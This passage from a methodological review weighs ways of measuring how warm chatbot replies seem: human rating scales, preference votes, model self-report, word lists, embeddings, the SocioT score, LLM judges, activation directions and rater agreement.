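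The warmth factor that Wu and colleagues found is harder to interpret. Its final list of 11 words includes neither "warm" nor "friendly", and eight are negative words that the team marked for reverse scoring, such as "depressive", "cunning", "unstable" and "odd". People often answer negative items alike just because they are negative, so the factor may partly reflect the wording. Two of the eight, "isolated" and "silent", loaded in the opposite direction from the other six.

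The analysis also involved several choices that favoured a tidy result. Wu and colleagues kept two factors after inspecting a plot, although eight passed a common cut-off. They then removed words that did not clearly fit either factor or that fit both, which left 36 of the 49. The two factors explained 53% of the variation in the ratings of those words. The result is a reasonable hypothesis about how people see language models, but it needs a confirmatory test on new participants.

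The robot scale, too, fit the Portuguese data of Oliveira and colleagues only after they shortened it. But Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Scheunemann and others (2020) in which warmth and competence best predicted which robot behaviour people preferred. The two dimensions can therefore be useful for machines even when the word lists fit badly.

### Is a chatbot as warm as a person?

Wu and colleagues also used a short seven-point scale that measured warmth with "warm" and "friendly" and competence with "intelligent" and "competent". On it, 207 people rated the language models they had used and most of the people they had met. The models averaged 5.11 for warmth and the people 5.06, a difference easily explained by chance. The models scored higher for competence, at 5.16 against 4.81.

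Comparing the warmth of language models with that of the average person requires scalar invariance, meaning that people use each word in the same way for both. Wu and colleagues did not test for this, so their results don't establish that language models now seem as warm as the average person. Participants may call a chatbot "friendly" because it is polite, but call a person "friendly" only after that person does something kind.

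Ratings also differed by the rater's gender. Men rated language models as slightly warmer than people. Women showed no clear difference, though their average ratings were higher for people. If a later survey recruited a larger share of men, the models' advantage could grow even if neither the models nor anyone's opinion had changed.

In another part of the research, 178 people from the same pool of recruits rated a single model they knew well. Their warmth and competence scores correlated at only 0.30, so the two scores were clearly distinct. They also predicted different attitudes:

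| Attitude | Weight of warmth | Weight of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the model | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Intending to keep using it | 0.19 | 0.45 |

These weights are standardised, so they can be compared. They support measuring the two dimensions separately, although the link between warmth and liking comes partly from how liking was measured. The liking questionnaire included items on whether the model was kind, polite and approachable, which is close to measuring warmth again.

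### Can preference votes reveal warmth?

Asking people for ratings is slow, while votes between chatbots already exist in large numbers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. In 2024, two researchers published an attempt to recover warmth and competence from such votes. They used data from April and May 2023 and proceeded as follows:

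1. They kept the 22,056 votes that visitors had cast on English conversations without knowing the chatbots' names. These covered 17 chatbots.
2. For each pair, they took the share of votes that went to the stronger chatbot and subtracted 0.5. They treated the result as the distance between the two. An even split gives a distance of 0, and a chatbot that always wins is 0.5 away from its opponent.
3. They used multidimensional scaling, a method that places points on a map so that the distances between them match a given table. A two-dimensional map reproduced 89% of the variation in the distances.
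4. They gave each chatbot competence scores from six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. For warmth, they ran ten automated measures, such as politeness, caring and optimism, on its replies.
5. They looked for the direction on the map that best matched each score. The competence scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with the map, and the warmth scores had one of 0.40.

They concluded that people perceive chatbots mainly in terms of warmth and competence. The votes don't support so strong a conclusion.

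The main problem is that votes record which chatbot people prefer, while the method requires data on which chatbots seem alike. Suppose one chatbot is friendly but vague, and another is precise but cold. If half of the voters prefer each, the distance between them is zero, even though they are easy to tell apart. Two chatbots with the same manner would be far apart if voters preferred one because it made fewer mistakes.

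A two-dimensional map also does not show that people judged two things. GPT-4 was 0.26 away from a chatbot called Vicuna-13b, which was 0.31 away from one called Llama-13b. These three points cannot lie on a straight line in that order, however people made their choices, because GPT-4 and Llama-13b would then be 0.57 apart and no distance can exceed 0.5.

A single quality score for each chatbot predicts the distance well. Under the formula that reward models use, GPT-4's 76% of the votes against Vicuna-13b is a lead of 1.15 points, and Vicuna-13b's 81% against Llama-13b is a lead of 1.45. The sum gives GPT-4 a lead of 2.60 points over Llama-13b, which corresponds to 93% of the votes and a distance of 0.43, compared with an observed distance of 0.42.

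The calculation fits less closely for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a chatbot called MPT-7b-chat. It predicts a distance of 0.28 between the first and the last, but the votes gave 0.35, so quality alone may not fully explain the distances. But distances of this kind tend to bend a single ranking into an arc, with the best and worst chatbots at its ends and the middling ones at its top. That could also explain the study's finding that warmth peaked among chatbots of moderate competence.

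The small number of chatbots is another weakness. With 17 points and two coordinates to fit, a score unrelated to the votes would typically reach a correlation of about 0.35. Correlations for the ten warmth measures ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. All ten pointed in roughly the same direction, but they overlapped heavily, so they don't count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Also, no person rated how warm the chatbots were.

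### Which items carry over?

The best of the human scales, from Koch and colleagues, has four warmth words: "warm", "friendly", "honest" and "sincere". "Warm" and "friendly" transfer easily to chatbots because they can describe the manner of a reply. A reader can call an answer about leftover rice friendly without having an opinion on what a language model is.

"Honest" and "sincere" are harder to apply. Calling a chatbot sincere presupposes that it means something by what it says. "Honest" can mean that a chatbot does not try to deceive, which is a matter of intent, or that its statements are true, which is largely a matter of competence. A release that made fewer factual errors could therefore score higher on "honest" without any change in intent.

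Dropping moral words altogether would go too far, though, because a scale without a morality facet would miss much of what people say about chatbots. Participants used moral words freely in the open descriptions McKee and colleagues collected, with some calling AI systems "fair and impartial" and others calling them untrustworthy. Among the words Wu and colleagues gathered, those about morality were over three times as common as those about sociability.

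The table gives a provisional judgement on the main candidates.

| Word | When the subject is a chatbot | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, friendly | Describe the manner of a reply | Keep |
| Caring | Clearly concerns goodwill, but some raters may deny that software can care | Keep, with a "does not apply" option |
| Well-intentioned | Closest to the definition of warmth, but may not move with "warm" | Test alongside the others |
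| Sincere | Presupposes that the speaker means something | Keep, with a "does not apply" option |
| Honest | Can refer to intent or to accuracy | State which one is meant |
| Fair | Suits replies about disputes or decisions, and few others | Use only for such replies |
| Trustworthy, patient | Behaved like competence words in the study of language models | Leave out of the warmth score |
| Capable, skilled | Describe performance | Keep |
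| Confident | Can describe wording as well as ability | Score separately from ability |
| Determined | Suits an agent at work on a long task better than a single reply | Usually leave out |

Without the "does not apply" option, a scale can understate the change between releases. In an invented example, 30 of 100 raters believe that software cannot be sincere and give every chatbot a 1. The other 70 give the old release an average of 4.5 and the new one 5.0, a rise of 0.5, but the overall average rises by only 0.35, from 3.45 to 3.80.

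If the replies did not improve but ten of the sceptics changed their minds about software between the two surveys, the average would also be (20 × 1 + 80 × 4.5) / 100 = 3.80. Without a separate count of the people who reject the question, a researcher could not tell whether the chatbot had become more sincere or the public had become less sceptical.

Asking about the reply instead of the chatbot would also help. More people can answer "How sincere does this reply sound?" because they don't need a theory of machine minds to do so. But this shifts the question from character toward style. A reader may think a reply sounds sincere and still believe its sincerity is a sales technique. Researchers who care about that suspicion need to ask about it directly.

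Any of these changes produces a new scale that needs its own evidence. None of McKee et al., Wu et al. or Kadambi et al. tested whether people use the items in the same way for different chatbots. Until someone tests this with three or four good items per facet, a half-point difference between two releases could come from a change in how people use one of the words.

### Giving the questionnaire to the model

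A researcher can give a language model a questionnaire too, by sending it each statement, such as "I am friendly", and asking for a number from 1 to 7. Wu and colleagues cite one such study, *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024). Its subtitle reports two findings that matter for tracking warmth: "limited temporal stability, but highlighted prosociality".

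A model's answers can change from one occasion to the next, so a researcher has to test each version several times. Small details, such as the order of the questions, may also affect the answers. A careful test would therefore shuffle the questions and word each one in several ways.

A warmth scale should include opposite items. Suppose a model answers 6 out of 7 to both "I am friendly" and "I am unfriendly". A researcher who used only positive items would record a 6. With both items, the second answer is reversed to a 2, and the average is 4, the middle of the scale. The model has only shown a tendency to agree with statements, though the average might look like a moderate opinion.

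In answering prosocial items, a model may describe itself as considerate because its replies are considerate, or because its training favoured attractive descriptions of itself, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish between these causes. Also, if a model already gives itself the maximum score of 7 for "friendly", "caring" and "honest", the next version cannot score higher, however much warmer its replies become.

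The usual statistics for scales also need rethinking. Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis depend on differences between respondents, such as friendly people agreeing with all the friendliness items and unfriendly people disagreeing. A thousand runs of one model all come from a single respondent and differ mostly by chance. A researcher can create larger differences by having the model play various characters, but the results then describe those characters and not the model's usual persona.

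Most importantly, a model's description of itself may differ from the impression it makes on people. Human ratings are needed to show whether the two agree for a given model. A researcher could give the model the same nine sets of instructions used in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, have it fill in the questionnaire under each, and compare its answers with the ratings from people who talked with it.

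But this check would be too easy to pass, because a model instructed to be minimally warm could answer the questionnaire by repeating its instructions. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on warmer replies would be a harder test, because they have no such instructions to repeat. If both people and the models themselves rated the retrained models as warmer, self-report would have some validity as a sign of changes in training. If only the human ratings rose, self-report would be a poor measure of the kind of drift that matters here.

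The main arguments for self-report are its speed and consistency. A chatbot can complete a questionnaire in seconds, so a researcher could run it hundreds of times on the day of a release, while the old version is still available for comparison. Self-report also uses no human raters, whose changing expectations could affect the scores, and the questions can stay the same for years.

What a model says about itself is also part of its behaviour. Users do ask chatbots what they are like, and a developer may train an assistant to answer in a particular way. If one release calls itself a neutral tool and the next calls itself a caring companion, the persona has changed in a way that users can notice. A questionnaire could measure that change quite well, as long as the researcher reports it as a change in self-description. It could also be an inexpensive screening test, where a large shift would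 prompt a proper study with human raters. But that study would still be needed if the score stayed the same, because a model can become much friendlier in its replies while describing itself the same way.

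## How do automated methods score the warmth of a reply?

A researcher comparing two releases on thousands of questions can't have people read every reply, but software can score them all in hours. The methods range from counting friendly words to asking another language model for a rating. But researchers designed many of these methods to measure the warmth of the people a text describes, which can be very different from the warmth of its writer.

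### The writer and the person described

Suppose a user says that their boss mocked them in a meeting. Here are two invented replies:

- **Reply A:** "Your boss sounds cruel. I'm sorry, you didn't deserve that."
- **Reply B:** "Your boss is a kind and honest person. The fault is probably yours."

A study of personas has to measure speaker warmth, which is the warmth that readers attribute to the writer of a text. This can differ from the warmth of the person being described, since a reply can describe a cold person but come across as warm, or the reverse.

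The best collection of rated sentences measures the warmth of the person described. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) pairs social media posts with people or groups that the posts mention, such as Hillary Clinton or religious people. For each of the 1,633 pairs, raters judged how trustworthy, sociable and competent the post made its target seem. Reply A would score low by that standard because its target is the boss.

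The same confusion can arise with text from chatbots. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three language models to list 50 characteristics of each of 87 social groups, and sorted the answers with word lists. On a scale from −1 to 1, ChatGPT's answers averaged 0.28 for sociability and 0.30 for morality. These scores measure how favourably ChatGPT described the groups, and a later version could score higher without being any friendlier to its users.

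### Counting words

The simplest method looks up each word of a reply in a list of warm and cold words. In *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021) began with 341 words from the psychological literature, including "friendly" and "insincere". These covered only 20% of the words people used to describe social groups, so the researchers added related words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, until they had 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries. The larger set covered 84% of the answers in a new sample.

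In *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) had people rate about 26,000 words from −3 to 3 for their association with trustworthiness and, separately, with sociability. The ratings were very reliable. When Mohammad split the raters in half at random, the two halves' scores correlated at 0.94 or more. A word's warmth score is whichever of its two scores is further from zero. "Uplifting", for example, scores 3 for sociability and 0.67 for trustworthiness, so its warmth score is 3.

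Mohammad scores a text by subtracting the percentage of clearly cold words from the percentage of clearly warm ones. The average across 3.1 million Twitter posts was 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a score of zero is not neutral, and scores are meaningful only when compared with each other.

This method would probably rank the two replies about the boss in the wrong order, since "cruel" counts against Reply A while "kind" and "honest" count in favour of Reply B. It also misses negation and sarcasm, so it counts two warm words in "That wasn't kind or fair" and at least one in "How generous of him to blame you".

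Some of these errors cancel when two releases are compared. If both releases negate warm words equally often, negation lowers the accuracy of both scores but leaves the difference between them about right. The errors don't cancel if one release has started to discuss users' feelings about difficult people more openly, because it would use more cold words as a result of becoming more sympathetic.

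Mohammad warns against judging a single sentence by its words, and recommends comparing large amounts of text and describing the result as a change in word use. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske tested their dictionaries only on descriptions of people and say that using them to study a text's author would need further validation. Word lists are still useful for explaining a change found by another method, because they show exactly which words became more common.

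### Measuring distance from warm words

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a researcher can measure how close a reply is to words such as "friendly" even if it contains none of them.

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, averaged the embeddings of known warm words and of known cold words, then placed other words between the two averages. With the best embeddings, this method correctly classified 85% of words as warm or cold. They tested only single words, so the method may be less accurate on whole replies.

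Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, extended the idea to whole sentences. Their method works as follows:

1. Average the embeddings of warmth words such as "friendly" and "sincere", and scale the result to length 1. This gives a warmth axis, w. Competence words such as "capable" and "intelligent" give a competence axis, c.
2. Compute the embedding of the text, x.
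3. Multiply the embeddings number by number and add up the products. This gives the text's closeness to warmth (a = x·w), its closeness to competence (b = x·c) and the overlap between the axes (d = w·c).
4. Remove the overlap: warmth = (a − d × b) / (1 − d²).

If a text has a closeness of 0.50 to warmth and 0.40 to competence, and the axes overlap by 0.60, its warmth score is (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.41. If its closeness to competence were 0.60 instead, its warmth score would be 0.22, because more of its closeness to warmth would come from the overlap.

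The correction becomes unstable when the axes are nearly parallel, and they may well be. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske found a similarity of 0.896 between the averages of their warmth and competence dictionaries, though they used different embeddings and included negative words. With an overlap of 0.9, the divisor in the last step is 0.19, so an accidental change of 0.01 in a text's closeness to warmth would move its score by about 0.05.

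Topic is a bigger problem, because an explanation of where the word "sincere" comes from would be close to the warmth axis even if its tone were dry. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions of people in pictures, so it made sense to look for warmth in the content. To measure the speaker's warmth, a researcher could build the axis from pairs of whole replies that give the same information, one warmly and one coldly, like the two replies about leftover rice. Subtracting the average cold reply from the average warm one would remove much of the effect of topic. This axis would need its own test against human ratings.

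### Emotion and politeness classifiers

A classifier is a model that learns from texts people have labelled. It gives a new reply a probability for each label, such as 0.7 for "caring" and 0.1 for "angry". A researcher can then average each label's probability over all the replies from a release. Unlike a word list, a classifier can use word order and context, so it is more likely to handle negation correctly.

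The main weakness of emotion and politeness classifiers is that they measure emotion and politeness rather than warmth. An emotion classifier may detect anger in "You must be furious, and I don't blame you", although the user is the angry one and the reply is sympathetic. A politeness classifier may give higher scores to hedging, which Zhao and Hawkins warned can seem cold.

Sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is, has a similar problem. In a subset of the posts that Ayesh and colleagues studied, sentiment correlated at 0.73 with sociability and 0.72 with trust, but also at 0.61 with competence. A rise in sentiment could therefore reflect praise of any kind. Choi and colleagues add that human feedback has made many models' output generally positive, which makes it harder to distinguish between them by sentiment score.

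A researcher could instead train a classifier on warmth ratings. Ayesh and colleagues did this, but 62% of the posts in their data portrayed their target as unsociable, and the highest ratings were rare. A classifier trained on such data learns mostly to distinguish hostile posts from the rest, whereas comparing assistants would require it to distinguish a friendly reply from a slightly friendlier one.

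### SocioT Warmth

Cheng and colleagues designed SocioT Warmth, one of the scores they introduced, to measure the impression a text gives of its writer. It uses GPT-2, an early language model whose weights are public. A language model can calculate the probability of any piece of text, so the method compares how likely a reply is to follow "The friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said".

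There are four phrases on each side:

- **Friendly:** "The friend said", "The lover said", "The mentor said", "The idol said".
- **Unfriendly:** "The stranger said", "The enemy said", "The examiner said", "The dictator said".

To choose pairs of warm and cold speakers, Cheng and colleagues had another language model fill in the speaker's name before many chatbot replies. They picked warm speakers from the common answers and matched each with a colder one from a similar setting, such as "idol" with "dictator". Leaving out individual phrases or pairs did not change their results.

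The score for a text s is

score(s) = log(F(s) / U(s)),

where F(s) is the total probability of the text with each friendly phrase in front of it, and U(s) is the same total for the unfriendly phrases. The logarithm is the natural one. GPT-2 reads only the first 300 characters of the text. The researchers repeat the calculation 100 times and average the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

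The table applies the formula to two short texts. The probabilities are invented and stand for trillionths.

| | "I'm so sorry to hear that." | "State your query." |
|---|---|---|
| The friend said | 6 | 1 |
| The lover said | 3 | 0.2 |
| The mentor said | 2 | 0.5 |
| The idol said | 1 | 0.3 |
| Friendly total | 12 | 2 |
| The stranger said | 4 | 1.5 |
| The enemy said | 1 | 0.5 |
| The examiner said | 0.5 | 1.5 |
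| The dictator said | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unfriendly total | 6 | 4 |
| Ratio | 2 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.69 | −0.69 |

The probabilities cover the phrase as well as the text after it. If GPT-2 assigns the friendly phrases twice the probability of the unfriendly ones before any text follows, every score is 0.69 too high, and the first text in the table is actually neutral. The excess cancels when a researcher subtracts one score from another, so the difference between these two texts is still 1.39.

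The 100 runs are a limited safeguard because they average out noise in calculating the probability of one fixed text, but not the variation between a chatbot's answers to the same question.

#### How well it was tested

Four students who knew the project each judged 600 texts, half from language models and half from the web. For warmth, they decided whether each of 120 texts was more likely to come from a warm or a cold source. Their agreement was moderate for warmth (above 0.4 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and higher for human-like tone (above 0.6). Texts that most of the students considered warm had clearly higher automated warmth scores on average, and the sign of the score tended to match the students' judgment.

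This is reasonable evidence that the score can separate warm texts from cold ones. It doesn't show that a slightly higher score means a slightly warmer text, because the students gave only yes-or-no answers.

Cheng and colleagues measured status instead of competence, because they found they could not separate competence from the topic of the prompt. Their measure compares phrases such as "He commanded" and "He pleaded". They justify the substitution with research in which the perceived status and competence of social groups correlated at 0.9 on average, but that correlation may not hold for replies. "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance" scored high on status and "What is cryptography?" scored low, which has more to do with giving instructions and asking questions than with ability.

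#### Where it can go wrong

Topic affects the warmth score too. High-scoring texts contained more positive words and more personal pronouns, especially "you", while low-scoring texts had longer words and sentences and more words about politics and power. For example, a factual statement about a voting system, "This election used FPTP", scored as cold, and "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" scored as warm although it expresses no goodwill towards the reader. A release that received more political questions would probably seem colder.

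The choice of phrases affects the score too. A friend differs from a stranger in familiarity as much as in goodwill, and "The stranger said" is also the unfriendly phrase in Cheng and colleagues' separate score for social closeness. That phrase may have a large influence, because the formula adds probabilities and so gives common phrases more weight than rare ones. An assistant that became more casual could score higher without seeming better intentioned. The score also can't distinguish a change in sociability from one in morality.

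The 300-character limit is the most serious problem for tracking releases. It covers about the first 50 words, or a tenth of a 3,000-character reply. For example, an old release might open with "Great question! I'd love to help", while the new one begins with the answer and ends with a kind word about the user's situation. The new release could score much lower even if readers found both equally warm. The students' task would not have revealed this, because the students also seem to have read only openings, judging by the published examples, which break off mid-word. Averaging the scores of every 300-character stretch would cover the whole reply, but nobody has validated the score for middles and endings.

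SocioT can score 100,000 texts in under ten hours on one graphics processor. It uses GPT-2, and the same copy of that model will give the same reply practically the same score years from now.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to rate a reply's warmth or choose the warmer of two replies. It can follow an instruction to rate the writer's warmth and ignore how the reply portrays other people, so it is the most direct automated measure of speaker warmth.

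Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*. They sent scripted messages from a distressed user to a voice model and collected 532 replies. GPT-4o then read each reply with the message before it and scored the reply's warmth from 0 to 3. In the same call, it also judged whether the voice model had promised lasting companionship or accepted a role such as therapist.

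Psychologists' scales can supply the questions. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked people how far they agreed that a chatbot's answers were warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic. The first three would suit a judge's prompt well. "Enthusiastic" is a weaker choice, since a salesperson can be enthusiastic without meaning well. A prompt based on such items could work like this:

1. Define warmth as the impression that the writer means well toward the user, and tell the judge to disregard how the reply portrays anyone else.
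2. Show the user's message and the reply, without naming the model that wrote it.
3. Ask about one item at a time, with answers from 1 to 7.
4. Average the answers over the items, and then over all the replies from a release.

Ayesh and colleagues also used a separate prompt for each trait and told the models to read each post as an average person would. They explained sarcasm and irony because models had taken ironic posts literally in early trials. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), the judges scored users' metaphors separately for warmth and general positivity, and gave a reason and an excerpt as evidence. If the two scores always move together, the judge may not be distinguishing warmth from positivity.

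#### Biases in the judge's scores

Model judges can overrate warmth. In *Artificial Impressions*, three small models wrote messages in the voice of users with particular traits, such as friendly or vicious. When the researchers presented a message as the user's own and asked "What is your impression of me?", the models mostly answered "warm" and identified the intended warmth about half the time, no better than guessing. When the question was about "the author of the following text", accuracy rose to between 62% and 81%. Researchers should therefore have the judge rate replies as a third party and check that its scores aren't all near the maximum.

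Surface features can also mislead a judge. Ayesh and colleagues tried adding rated examples to the prompt, a common way to show a model how to use a scale. GPT-4o's accuracy on sociability fell from 44% to 38%, though GPT-5.2's rose from 31% to 40%. After examining cases where the examples had led to wrong ratings, the team suspected that the models were giving too much weight to capital letters and exclamation marks. They also found that the models had taken some sarcasm literally. Such a judge might therefore give a release a different warmth score just because it used more exclamation marks.

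Length and style could also bias the score. A longer reply has more room for friendly phrases, and a judge model may count thoroughness as care. The judge may also score replies higher when they resemble its own writing, which would be a particular problem if it came from the same developer as one of the releases.

A researcher can test whether length affects the scores by adding neutral sentences to a sample of replies and scoring them again. If this padding raises scores by 0.3 points, and the new release's replies score 0.3 points higher than the old release's and are longer by the same amount as the padding, length alone could explain the whole difference. To test for the effect of style, the researcher can repeat the comparison with judges from several developers and see whether the result depends on who made the judge.

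A judge that reads only text also misses vocal cues such as speed, pitch and volume. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o's warmth scores rose gradually over each conversation. But when the user asked for companionship or therapy, the model's voice was faster, lower and quieter than at the start, which the researchers interpret as a shift away from warmth. Listeners might therefore have noticed a smaller increase in warmth than the transcripts suggest.

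LLM judges are the best choice for a main automated score, as long as the researcher runs these tests. The judges agree with people better on a model's average than on single replies, according to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). SocioT is a good second score because it works very differently from a judge. If both give a new release a higher warmth score, the increase is less likely to be due to the quirks of one method.

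### Directions inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download them, researchers can record these numbers and look for a pattern that corresponds to a trait.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a method for finding a direction in a model's activations that represents altruism, and the same method would also work for warmth. The researchers had a 28-layer model process pairs of replies, one altruistic and one not, and averaged the activations over each reply. They then subtracted the average for the non-altruistic replies from the average for the altruistic ones. The resulting direction points from less altruism to more.

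To score a new reply with such a direction, a researcher multiplies the reply's activations by it, number by number, and adds the products. In an invented example with two numbers instead of the thousands that real models use, warm replies average (3, 1) and cold replies average (1, 2), so the direction is (2, −1). A reply at (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, and a reply at (1, 1) scores 1.

Some evidence suggests that models represent a speaker's warmth in their activations. In *Artificial Impressions*, researchers trained linear probes, which learn a weight for each activation, to recognise whether a message came from a warm or a cold user. The best probes were right 80% to 90% of the time, more often than the same models were when asked directly. But the messages came from simulated users, and the probes would need new tests on assistants' replies.

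Scoring each release with its own activations can produce misleading comparisons. The same numbers can represent different things in two models, so a higher score in one doesn't mean it is warmer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested whether probes for truthfulness and sentiment could be translated from one model to another. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the original probes' performance above chance, which leaves room for errors larger than a small change in warmth. It is safer to have one fixed open-weight model read the replies from both releases, and this also works for assistants whose weights are secret.

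The same research found that the direction that best detects a trait is usually not the one that best changes a model's behaviour. A direction that makes a model much friendlier when added to its activations may therefore be a mediocre measure of friendliness. A warmth direction could also measure something broader than warmth. Anthropic found an "Assistant Axis" in open-weight models, a direction linked to Assistant-like behaviour and to helpful, professional characters in general. If a warmth direction largely overlaps with that axis, a higher score may only mean that a reply sounds more like a typical assistant.

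A direction also depends on the replies used to create it. *Persona Vectors in Games* used GPT-4.1-mini to select replies that were altruistic enough to include. If a judge selected the examples for a warmth direction and counted exclamation marks as warmth, that error could affect every score made with the direction.

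## How reliable are human raters, and do automated scores agree with them?

An automated warmth score is useful only if it tracks people's impressions, so researchers have to test it against human ratings. But people often disagree about the same reply, and their ratings also depend on what they see and what they know about the reply's source. Averaging ratings from more people removes much of the effect of this disagreement, but not the errors that raters share. In recent tests, LLM judges agreed with trained raters about as well as trained raters agreed with each other, but the LLMs tended to score replies too high. Most of these tests measured empathy, which overlaps with warmth but is not the same.

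### Who rates, and what they see

An outside reader has to guess what a user wanted from a conversation. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) had 109 employees of a technology company use chatbots whenever they needed help and rate the empathy of each reply. One participant marked a chatbot down for not offering videos, but had never asked for any. GPT-4o then read the transcripts and estimated how empathetic each user had found the chatbot. Its estimates correlated with the users' ratings at only 0.37. It chose the right level out of five 49% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing "very good".

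Human readers also have trouble identifying writers' emotions. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people and language models labelled the emotions in posts whose writers had already labelled them. Agreement with the writers never exceeded 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Users can also miss real differences between chatbots. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested exercise-coaching chatbots with different levels of empathy. An LLM judge could tell the levels apart, but users struggled to.

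Outside readers have the clear advantage of being able to compare two releases' answers to the same question side by side. Suppose a strict rater would give the old reply a 3 and the new one a 4, while a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 6. If the lenient rater sees only the old reply and the strict rater only the new one, the old release seems warmer. If both raters see both replies, they agree that the new one is warmer. But choosing the warmer of two replies doesn't show whether both are cold.

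Side-by-side choices are still noisy. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose the more empathic of two conversations that a language model had scored. The odds that people agreed with the model rose 15% with each extra point between the two scores. If people split evenly when the scores are equal, they would choose the higher-scored conversation 54% of the time when it leads by one point and 67% of the time when it leads by five.

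Raters may also overlook a difference when they see the replies side by side. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer people who were venting or seeking advice, sometimes as a friend and sometimes as a therapist. The friend agreed with the user's account 13 percentage points more often. But when 94 people compared such replies to the same post, they rated the two roles about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). A researcher studying warmth therefore has to ask raters about warmth directly instead of asking which reply is better.

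Ratings can also depend on whether people judge one reply or a whole conversation. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had a simulated user hold 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots and looked for 14 human-like behaviours, including empathy and validation. For most of these behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test of first replies would have missed those cases.

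Averaging the scores of separate replies can understate how much one cold reply spoils a user's impression of a conversation. In conversations averaging ten turns, Suh and colleagues found that users gave an overall rating 0.66 points lower, on a five-point scale, if at least one reply seemed poor to them. But if nine replies score 4.5 and one scores 2, the average is only 0.25 points lower than if all ten scored 4.5.

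Finally, raters' beliefs about who wrote a text affect their ratings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic when its label named an AI rather than a human as the author. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the advantage disappeared when people believed an AI had answered them.

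Those experiments compared AI with humans, but a model's name could have a similar effect. According to the subtitle of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models "reflect expectations more than performance", which is another reason to hide the name from raters. To measure how much the name matters, researchers can vary it separately from the text, as Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) did with replies from ChatGPT and physicians in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*.

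### How closely raters agree about warmth

W&C-Sent, a dataset of 1,633 pairs of posts and targets by Ayesh and colleagues, includes detailed figures on agreement about warmth itself. None of the posts is an assistant's reply, and the target in 63% of the pairs is Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. The other pairs concern Barack Obama and various social groups.

Four to seven people rated each pair on each trait, from −3 to 3. Trust, sociability and competence had mostly different raters, which limits the halo effect. Ayesh and colleagues also mixed in test sentences with clear answers, and usually discarded the work of anyone who got more than 20% of them wrong.

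| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

To calculate split-half reliability, Ayesh and colleagues randomly divided each post's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across all posts. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the mean correlation so that the result did not depend on any single split.

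Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, compares individual ratings instead of averages:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two ratings. Suppose this averages 1.2 for two ratings of the same post and 3.0 for two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is then 1 − 1.2/3.0 = 0.60. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

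Raters agreed more about both components of warmth than about competence, but all the raters of a post gave the same score in only 3% of cases. They all agreed on whether the score was low, neutral or high in 27%.

Ayesh and colleagues then tested how well language models predicted the average human rating, rounded to a whole number. The table compares two OpenAI models, which were given no rated examples, with BERTweet, a small model that the team trained on part of the dataset. Each cell shows the share of predictions that matched the rounded rating exactly, then the share within one point of it.

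| | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43%, 91% | 44%, 92% | 34%, 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41%, 87% | 31%, 83% | 28%, 73% |
| BERTweet | 35%, 83% | 46%, 88% | 36%, 86% |
| Always the most common score | 22%, 58% | 26%, 67% | 24%, 60% |

The figures for accuracy within one point are less impressive than they look, because one point is a wide margin on a seven-point scale and a program that gave every post the same sociability score would reach 67%. Scores that are often off by a point can still detect a half-point change in a release's average, but only if they are too high as often as they are too low for both releases.

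### How many raters are enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability improves when a researcher averages several raters. It has the same form as the earlier formula for Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of items. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has the reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

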